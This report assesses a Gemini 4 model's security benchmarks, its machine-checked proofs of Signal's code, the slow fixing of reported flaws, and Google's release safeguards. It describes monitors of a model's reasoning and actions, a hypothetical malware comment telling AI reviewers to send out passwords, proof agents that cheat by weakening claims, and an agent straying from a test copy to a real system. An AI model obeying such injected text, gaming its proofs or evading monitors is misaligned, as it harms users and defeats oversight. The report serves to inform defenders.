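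| 45 | GPT-6 Astra | 41.07% | $1.84 |

With 116 tasks, each leading score has a standard error of about four points, so Argon and GPT-6 Sol are effectively tied. Argon cost nearly four times as much per task.

GPT-6 Astra ranks only 45th, behind many cheaper models, and refusals may explain why. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, and the version of Astra that OpenAI released in September refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. Astra's score of 41.07% fits this explanation. Vals AI's overall figure appears to be the average of the two halves, and a model that repaired 46 of the 56 programs and crashed none of the 60 would get exactly that score. Other combinations would give the same number, but this is the most natural one. If it is right, Astra was good at repair, fixing 82% of the programs, and ranks low because of its safeguards.

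Opus 5.5 appears twice, and the difference is again large, with the entry labeled "CVP" scoring 19 points more than the ordinary version. "CVP" presumably stands for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes restrictions for approved defenders. Google's figures for Carbon come from tests without guardrails, so the public version could score much lower on CyberBench than they suggest. Argon's high rank shows that Vals AI could test at least one Gemini 4 model without many refusals.

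Another candidate is Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a set of 257 security challenges ranging from spotting flaws in code to breaking into badly configured cloud accounts. Google owns Wiz, so this isn't a neutral test of Google's models, but a Claude model ranked first on 31 August. The August ranking is older than every model in Google's October table, so it can't be used to confirm Google's later statement that Carbon led Wiz's tests of web penetration testing.

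The arena is more useful for comparing harnesses, because Wiz ran most of its models in several. Wiz gave each model three attempts at each challenge and counted the best one.

| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 26.2% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 47.0% | 15.5% |

The Claude and Gemini models score almost the same when each runs in its own maker's harness, Claude Code for Anthropic and Gemini CLI for Google. The Gemini model leads by 21 points when both run in Gemini CLI, but the Claude model leads by 21 in OpenCode, which belongs to neither company. A comparison in only one harness could therefore favor either model.

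These results are for older models, and newer ones may adapt better to unfamiliar software. But the results come from security tasks, whereas Google's Neon showed a similar effect on a coding test. The swings are also larger than any of Carbon's leads over GPT-6 Astra.

The arena's ranking also contains at least one apparent mistake. Wiz defines the overall score as the average of five category scores and lists 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The four category scores it shows for that model would average 42.2% even if the fifth were zero. The 39.2% matches the model's score for finding flaws in code, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

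Two security companies have tested GPT-6 Astra, but neither compared it directly with Carbon. Irregular, which ran its tests in cooperation with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. That improvement was proportionally much larger than the one on ExploitGym, where the score rose from 30.3% to 42.4%. The models' rankings may also depend on the kind of attack.

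Which model leads depends on the kind of defensive work. Astra is ten points ahead of Fable 5.1 on CWE-bench. On the secure-coding leaderboard in Endor Labs' *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Astra is slightly behind Fable 5.1, with 34.1% of Astra's solutions passing the security tests. Writing secure code is a different task from repairing planted flaws, but the harness may also explain part of the reversal, because Endor Labs runs Astra in Codex and Fable in Claude Code.

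### Newer models

Google has since published scores for Gemini 4 Neon alongside those for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Carbon isn't in the newer table on Google DeepMind's page, so its October scores appear here for comparison.

| Test | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 90.5% | 88.3% | — | 88.2% |
| CWE-bench v2 | 70.7% | 66.0% | 67.1% | 71.0% (version unclear) |
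| WebExploitBench v1.2 | 51.3% | — | 37.1% | — |

Carbon is now third on SEC-bench Pro, a tenth of a point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. That gap is less than one task, so the change in rank matters less than the fact that OpenAI has caught up. Neon leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 2.2 points, which is again smaller than the lead's standard error of about 3.2 points.

Neon scores slightly lower than Carbon on CWE-bench. If both were tested on version 2, the difference is too small to be meaningful, and the two models are about equally good at repair. If Carbon was tested on the original 100 tasks, the scores aren't comparable. Neon leads Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points and GPT-6.2 Sol by 4.7. If Google used all 250 tasks, the standard error of each gap is a little over four points, so these leads could also be due to chance.

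WebExploitBench has no October score for Carbon. Its name suggests that it tests attacks on websites and web applications. Among the three earlier benchmarks, that subject is mostly covered by CWE-bench, and only from the defender's side. Neon beats Opus 5.5 on WebExploitBench by 14.2 points, which would be about two standard errors if the benchmark has 100 tasks, and more if it has a larger set. As on ExploitGym, Google's clearest advantage over an Anthropic model is in attacking.

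The newer table has no ExploitGym row, so Carbon's 54.8% is still the highest ExploitGym score on Google DeepMind's page. However, the page gives no ExploitGym score for Neon or GPT-6.2 Sol. The table also leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to Carbon's closest rival, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Endor Labs has tested Fable 5.2 on secure coding, where it scored 36.9%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 34.1%.

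## What is known about Carbon's work on real software?

In the best-documented case, agents running on Carbon wrote mathematical proofs that code from libsignal, the library behind Signal's encryption, provides several of its main security guarantees. Google DeepMind published the proofs in November 2026. Google's other claims about Carbon's work on real software are single ratios or rankings, and news reports of them don't include the underlying numbers.

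### Secure code

In Google's internal tests, Carbon succeeded more than twice as often as Argon at generating secure code. The reports by Pogorelec, Constantin and Deutscher don't include either model's success rate, the number of tasks, the programming languages or how Google decided whether code was secure.

Argon must have succeeded on less than half of the tasks, because otherwise the ratio would put Carbon's success rate above 100%. The ratio doesn't determine Carbon's own rate, which could be 20% or 95%, for example.

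It is also unclear whether the code had to work. A badge program that rejects every name is safe from long names but useless to the hotel. Endor Labs avoids this problem by publishing separate scores for working code and secure code.

### The Chrome team's patches

The Chrome team reported that Carbon did more than ten times better than another lab's large model at generating high-quality patches. Kavukcuoglu's sentence about this result, which Deutscher quotes in full, doesn't define "better" or "high-quality", give the number of flaws, or show whether both models had the same tools and number of attempts.

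The most natural reading is that Carbon wrote over ten times as many good patches for the same flaws. Even then, the ratio says little without the rival's success rate. In both of these invented tests, Carbon does 11 times better:

| Invented test | Rival's good patches | Carbon's good patches | Flaws Carbon fails to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 of 200 | 176 of 200 | 24 |
| Second | 1 of 200 | 11 of 200 | 189 |

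In the first test, Carbon could take over much of the repair work. In the second, it would fail on almost every flaw, and one more good patch from the rival would cut the ratio from 11 to 5.5.

If the claim compares success rates, the rival fixed fewer than 10% of the flaws. That is surprisingly low, given that the OpenAI and Anthropic models in Google's table fixed 58% to 68% on CWE-bench. Chrome's flaws may be much harder to fix, or the rival may have been an older model or one whose safety filters blocked some of the work. "10X" may also refer to something else, such as good patches per dollar.

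Chrome's engineers are well qualified to judge patches for their own browser, so their report deserves some weight. Most of Chrome's code is open source, so outsiders could check the claim if they had a list of the patches the engineers accepted.

### Wiz's penetration tests

Wiz reported that Carbon led its benchmark tests of web penetration testing, the search for exploitable weaknesses in websites. Pogorelec's account of the claim doesn't name the other models or give any scores, so the size of Carbon's lead is unclear.

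A score would also need to include the number of false alarms. If a model reports 300 problems on a website and only five are real, whoever checks them has a lot of work.

The Culled Criterion describes these benchmarks as "tied to" Scan for Good, Wiz's free checks of public infrastructure. This is weak evidence, because the site credits the article to "AI-Assisted Editorial Staff" and the other launch reports don't mention the connection. Even if the connection is real, it is unclear whether Carbon examined the organisations' live websites, which would be work on real software, or practice sites with planted flaws, which would not.

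### How a machine-checked proof works

The public account of the Signal project is much fuller. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe the project in *AlphaProof Code*, a paper named after the system of agents they built.

Testing the badge program with a 200-letter name shows only what happens with that name. A tester could try a million names and still miss one that overflows the buffer, whereas a proof covers every possible name. Suppose the repaired program measures each name before copying it and rejects any name longer than 32 characters. Names of up to 32 characters fit in the buffer and longer ones are never copied, so no name can overflow it.

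Proofs about real programs have many cases, and people make mistakes in long arguments. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. DeepMind used Lean, a formal language whose core checking program is called the kernel. Machine checking suits language models well because they can write convincing arguments that are wrong, and the kernel will reject them.

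The project had four main steps:

1. Researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into precise statements in Lean, called specifications. Human experts reviewed every one, according to the DeepMind post quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.
2. The team used a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit ARM processors, to define what each machine instruction does.
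3. Agents running on Carbon wrote the proofs, and the kernel checked them against the approved specifications.
4. The agents audited the result and marked about 1% of it for closer human review.

Five people directed the agents, and the work took four weeks. The code contains about 140,000 machine instructions, according to *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The paper reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, or some 46 lines per instruction. The web description of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the number of lines of proof as "over three million".

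A reader of Schneier's blog asked who would read six million lines. Mostly nobody has to, because the kernel checks them, but people do need to read the specifications carefully. If the badge program's specification covered only names under 100 characters, the kernel could accept a valid proof even though a 200-letter name still caused an overflow.

Agents can also cheat at proofs by weakening the claim or adding unproved assumptions. The system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) wrote machine-checked proofs for two cryptographic libraries, but some of its apparent successes were false. Its designers added automatic checks that reject such changes. DeepMind's fixed, approved specifications guard against the same problem.

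### What the agents proved about Signal

The proofs cover one-to-one chats. Two devices first perform a handshake, called PQXDH, to agree on a shared secret. A second mechanism, the Triple Ratchet, then keeps changing the keys that encrypt the messages. There are ten theorems in all, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). These are the main guarantees:

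| Guarantee | What it means |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Outsiders can't read the messages |
| Authentication | An attacker can't pass off a forged message as a contact's |
| Forward secrecy | Someone who steals the current keys can't read older messages |
| Post-compromise security | After a temporary break-in, new messages can become private again |
| Handshake secrecy | An outsider can't work out the secret that the two devices agreed on |

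The team used two styles of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing. A computational proof, which is more realistic, treats messages as strings of bits and puts an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success, given certain assumptions about the encryption methods.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. Protection against a future quantum computer relies on a symbolic proof that covers only the handshake.

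Other researchers have worked on Signal. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) covers the design of an important part of the protocol, but programmers can make mistakes when they turn a sound design into code. A separate project, Signal Shot, aims to verify both the protocol and its Rust source code. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, is running the project with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation.

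A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and can introduce errors. DeepMind's agents worked on the compiled instructions, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

### What the proofs leave out

The guarantees depend on several assumptions, and some parts of Signal are outside the proofs altogether:

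- The underlying encryption methods must be sound. If a mathematician broke one of them, the proof would still be valid but users could lose the protection.
- About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description must be correct, because everything else rests on them.
- The team checked a small command-line program linked to libsignal version 0.105.4. The results should carry over to the phone apps only if those apps run the protocol code unchanged.
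- The proofs don't cover the generation of keys. If an attacker could predict a user's keys, the rest of the encryption would be little help.
- Group chats, accounts on several devices and side channels are also excluded. A side channel is an indirect leak, such as the time a calculation takes.

WhatsApp also uses the Signal protocol, but Antipov cites independent research that found differences between libsignal and the version in WhatsApp Web. Antipov also notes that an attacker may be able to link an extra device to someone's account and read the messages without breaking the encryption.

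### Proofs and bug hunting

When a search for bugs finds nothing, the program may be safe or the searcher may have missed something. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this ambiguity limits even advanced AI systems that find and fix bugs quickly. A proof rules out every bug that would violate the stated guarantees, including bugs nobody has thought of. Testing is still necessary because the proof doesn't cover problems outside those guarantees. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write verified security software, combines proofs with several kinds of test for this reason.

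DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it examined, which is what the team had hoped to establish.

If the agents fail to prove that the code meets a guarantee, the code may be wrong or the agents may not be good enough. To check that their system could recognise bad code, the researchers restored two old Signal bugs in test copies. One made the program save an unsafe session state, and the other disrupted a check on a public key during reconnection. The agents proved that each bug broke one of the guarantees. This is encouraging, but two bugs are a small sample, and both may have been in Carbon's training data.

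The project is good evidence that Carbon can do long, exacting work when a reliable checker catches its mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that Carbon is better than its rivals, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the specifications and the published accounts don't describe another model attempting the same proofs.

The amount of computing power the method needs is also unknown. Google told *Wired* that it needs a lot, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all software, according to VPNLab.io. The proofs apply only to one build of one version, so when Signal changes the code, someone has to check whether they still hold and repair any that don't.

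### Flaws credited to Carbon

Carbon is harder to connect with particular vulnerabilities. Google claims the model spent days fixing subtle bugs but, as Constantin and Pogorelec report it, doesn't name a program or give a count, and many bugs have nothing to do with security.

The most specific published findings come from the Signal project. Antipov reports that the team found 15 gaps and errors in earlier academic work on the Double Ratchet. The problems were in that earlier analysis, not in Signal's current code.

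It is unclear which security advisories, if any, describe flaws that Carbon helped find. An advisory may credit the person who reported a flaw without mentioning the model they used.

Accounts from early users would also help. The day after the announcement, The Culled Criterion listed case studies from Fairwind participants, with data on how long patches took, among the evidence that could change its view of Carbon. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, welcomed the proofs, saying the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy protections. This endorses the result, but it is not a review of Carbon by a team that used it.

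### Why finding flaws isn't enough

Before a vulnerability report protects anyone, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch, check that the patch doesn't break anything and release a new version. Users then have to install it. If models speed up only the search for flaws, reports pile up waiting to be confirmed.

Suppose a model finds 50 real flaws a week in a group of open-source projects, and the maintainers can fix 10. After ten weeks, they have fixed 100, and 400 are waiting. A model that works twice as fast would leave 900 waiting, with the same 100 fixed. The software would be somewhat safer in both cases, but no safer with the faster model. Meanwhile, attackers with similar models may find some of the same flaws.

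Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI suggests this is a real problem. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That is about 22 unfixed reports for every fix. The true backlog may be smaller, since some reports may be recent, mistaken or already fixed without an update to the ledger.

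Carbon could help with the backlog by supplying a patch with each report. The Chrome team's claim may therefore be the most important of the three, because good patches are scarcer than reports. Maintainers would still have to review each patch, since one can pass every automatic check and still be wrong.

It is unclear whether Google publishes a comparable ledger for Carbon. It has published totals for earlier tools, such as CodeMender's 72 fixes, but a count of fixes leaves out reports still waiting for one. To judge whether Carbon is making software safer, outsiders would need to know how many flaws it has reported, how many of those the maintainers accepted as real, and how long the fixes took.

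## Who could use Carbon's security abilities, and with what safeguards?

Paying customers have been able to use Carbon, with guardrails on, since 10 November 2026. For the 13 days before that, only cyber defenders Google had selected could use it.

### The staged release

Google gave Carbon to "a subset of cyber defenders" in the week of its announcement, 28 October. According to Pogorelec, Google planned to add more trusted partners gradually through the Fairwind Program and use their feedback to refine the safeguards. Developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait, though Google promised to release Carbon to them "as soon as possible" (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*).

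On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu announced that Carbon was available to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Argon had also gone to approved security partners 13 days before its wide release.

Price is not much of a barrier to using Carbon. In October, Google announced an introductory rate of $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $10 per million tokens of output. Both rates are set to double later.

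### Joining the Fairwind Program

Flynn wrote in September that Fairwind had more than 650 partners. Google gives priority to three groups:

- Governments and national cybersecurity agencies.
- Operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, phone networks, power companies and banks.
- Large technology platforms whose software many other organisations depend on.

Organisations apply to Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program through their Google Cloud account team. Google then runs a background check on the applicant's security history and ethical record, according to the program's web page.

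Only members' internal security, incident-response and penetration-testing teams may use the models. Members must track each employee's use and require a login method that resists phishing, and they can't share or resell access. Permitted work includes authorised attack simulations, malware analysis and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon: erst für Cyber-Verteidiger*, an article on the German site KIberblick, that members who use the model directly can also ask Google not to keep their data. A bank would have good reason to ask, since a list of its unfixed security flaws would be valuable to a thief. But Google would then have less to review if an employee misused the model, so the bank's own records would matter more.

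It is unclear whether members get Carbon with fewer guardrails. SecurityWeek reported in October that vetted defenders could use Argon without guardrails, and the same may be true of Carbon. However, Google wanted early users' feedback on the guardrails, so at least some of those users probably had them on.

### Testing by the US government

Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. The Culled Criterion and Cornelißen both mention this, but neither names the agency, describes the tests or gives a result. The agency is most likely the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested other companies' models under voluntary agreements.

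Without a published result, outsiders can't tell whether the testers had finished by 10 November or whether Google changed anything in response. The testing is therefore weak evidence that Carbon is safe to release.

### Safeguards against misuse

Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's. Pogorelec lists four parts: training, real-time defences against misuse, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and resistance to prompt injection.

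The training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but in security work a harmful request can be identical to a legitimate one. A tester whom the hotel has hired and a thief who wants its booking records might both ask for an exploit against the badge program. With only the request to go on, the model has to either refuse both or help both. Vetting helps because it gives Google information about the user that isn't in the request.

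Real-time defences check requests and answers while the model is working. Google researchers described one such defence, called a probe, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which focuses on cyber misuse. A probe is a small program that checks the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text for signs of misuse. The model already computes these numbers, so a probe adds very little computation.

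The researchers found that existing probes did badly on long inputs, a serious weakness in security work, where one harmful instruction may sit among thousands of lines of code. They designed probes that handled long inputs better. They also found that letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to a language model was accurate and took little compute. The launch reports don't mention whether Carbon uses this method.

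Monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself. For Argon, Google DeepMind describes monitors that follow the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and stop it when necessary. If the hotel asked an agent to attack a test copy of the badge program and the agent started planning to log in to the real booking system, a monitor could stop it before it did. Google also says it is isolating and sealing its test environments before high-risk training and evaluations. OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July shows why this isolation is necessary.

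The launch reports give no figures for how often Carbon's safeguards stop a harmful request or block a legitimate one. Those figures would help the public judge the released model's risk more than the three benchmark scores do, because Google measured those scores with the guardrails off.

### Instructions hidden in code

Google did publish a figure for prompt injection. No attack succeeded against Carbon on Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with 0.7% against Argon.

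A security agent is more exposed to such attacks than the email assistant that Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) uses as an example. The security agent may read code that an attacker wrote, and it can run commands. An attacker could use a comment in a piece of malware to tell AI reviewers that the file is harmless, or to instruct them to send the analyst's passwords to a certain address.

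Even Argon's low rate could matter, because an attacker can easily hide many instructions. If each had an independent 0.7% chance of working, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of 100 would work.

Carbon's result is better, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the benchmark had 1,000 attacks, a model that fell for 0.3% of such attacks would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Real attackers can also study a model and change their approach. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 post that testing only against fixed attacks gives a false sense of security. Cornelißen sensibly concludes that companies still need their own protections around an agent. A security team could run Carbon on a machine that holds no passwords and has no internet access.

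### Google's threshold for dangerous cyber abilities

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. Version 3.1, published in April, defines "critical capability levels" for several kinds of risk. A model reaches a level when it has the minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm by one of the main routes Google has identified. The cyber level covers models that help someone develop, prepare or carry out a cyberattack.

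Google also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model crosses one, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response can include changing the alert threshold.

Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. One consideration is whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards. If so, under the framework, the added risk from Google's model is probably low. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every company reasoned this way, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

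The framework requires Google to assess a new frontier model before its first outside release. Google must assess a later version only if its abilities have grown materially and Google believes the growth could undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable. Google can also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. That exception might cover Carbon's release to its first users in October, but not the public release in November.

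Carbon's large gain over Argon on ExploitGym looks like a material increase. Google assessed Argon in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on cybersecurity and independent external testing. The safety text on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 page still named only Argon on 30 November, and the launch reports for Carbon don't mention whether it reached the cyber level.

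### The missing model card

Google normally publishes its full evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, according to Google DeepMind's frontier safety page. Argon's entry in Google DeepMind's model card index is dated 13 October, the day of its wide release. Carbon had no entry on 23 November, and it is unclear whether Google has added one since.

Google has been criticized for a late model card before. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, and that critics considered this a breach of commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published the card.

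Outsiders would expect to find Google's judgement of Carbon's cyber risk in the card, and they need that judgement most when the public first gets access. Google may have run the tests even though the card is missing.

### The case for and against a head start

Flynn argues that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window", time to strengthen their systems before attackers can use the new abilities. Some evidence supports this. Cornelißen reports that Wiz used Argon to find the php2shell flaws in PHP on 19 August, almost two months before Argon's general release.

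Wiz belongs to Google, though, and had much longer than outside partners. Thirteen days is probably enough to find many flaws, but it leaves little time to fix them and install the fixes. A hospital, for example, may need to check that an update won't disrupt its equipment. Partners who joined after the first group had even less time.

The public version of Carbon has guardrails, so attackers didn't get everything defenders had when the 13-day head start ended. If Fairwind members can use Carbon without those guardrails, they keep their advantage as long as the guardrails hold. How well the guardrails work may therefore matter more than whether the head start lasts two weeks or four.

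The other objection concerns who gets protected first. The Culled Criterion points out that Google, which publishes the scores, also decides who may run the unrestricted model. Google has a commercial interest in that choice because applicants go through its cloud sales channel. Small companies and volunteer programmers are less likely to qualify, even though some volunteers maintain software that millions of people use.

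People left out of Fairwind still benefit when a member fixes shared software. A patch for PHP, for example, protects every website that installs it. That is a good reason to prioritize people who maintain widely used software, as Google partly does with its third group.

A longer head start would hold back attackers, but it would also prevent the many defenders outside the programme from using Carbon on their own code until it ended.

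### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic also reserve some security abilities for vetted users. OpenAI has offered them separate models, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Anthropic offers them Mythos, the less filtered version of Fable. Cornelißen compares Fairwind with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, whose partners were the only ones allowed to use Mythos.

Carbon's restricted period mainly gave early users a head start before the public got the model too. Anthropic's split between Mythos and Fable is more lasting, because the public gets only the version with stricter filters. Google's approach would be closer to Anthropic's if Fairwind members kept a version of Carbon without guardrails.

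OpenAI argues that companies need several kinds of safeguard, not vetting alone. All three companies now combine vetting with filters, so their approaches differ mainly in the details.

OpenAI has been more open about its danger threshold. It announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities under its safety framework, having rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. *OpenAI's Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, by Park, reports that OpenAI then confirmed in GPT-6 Astra's system card of 3 September that the model had reached the critical level. Park adds that Astra's reasoning is much harder to read than its predecessor's, which would make Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI and Google define their critical levels differently, so Astra's rating doesn't settle how Google should have rated Carbon, even though Carbon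 scored higher on ExploitGym.
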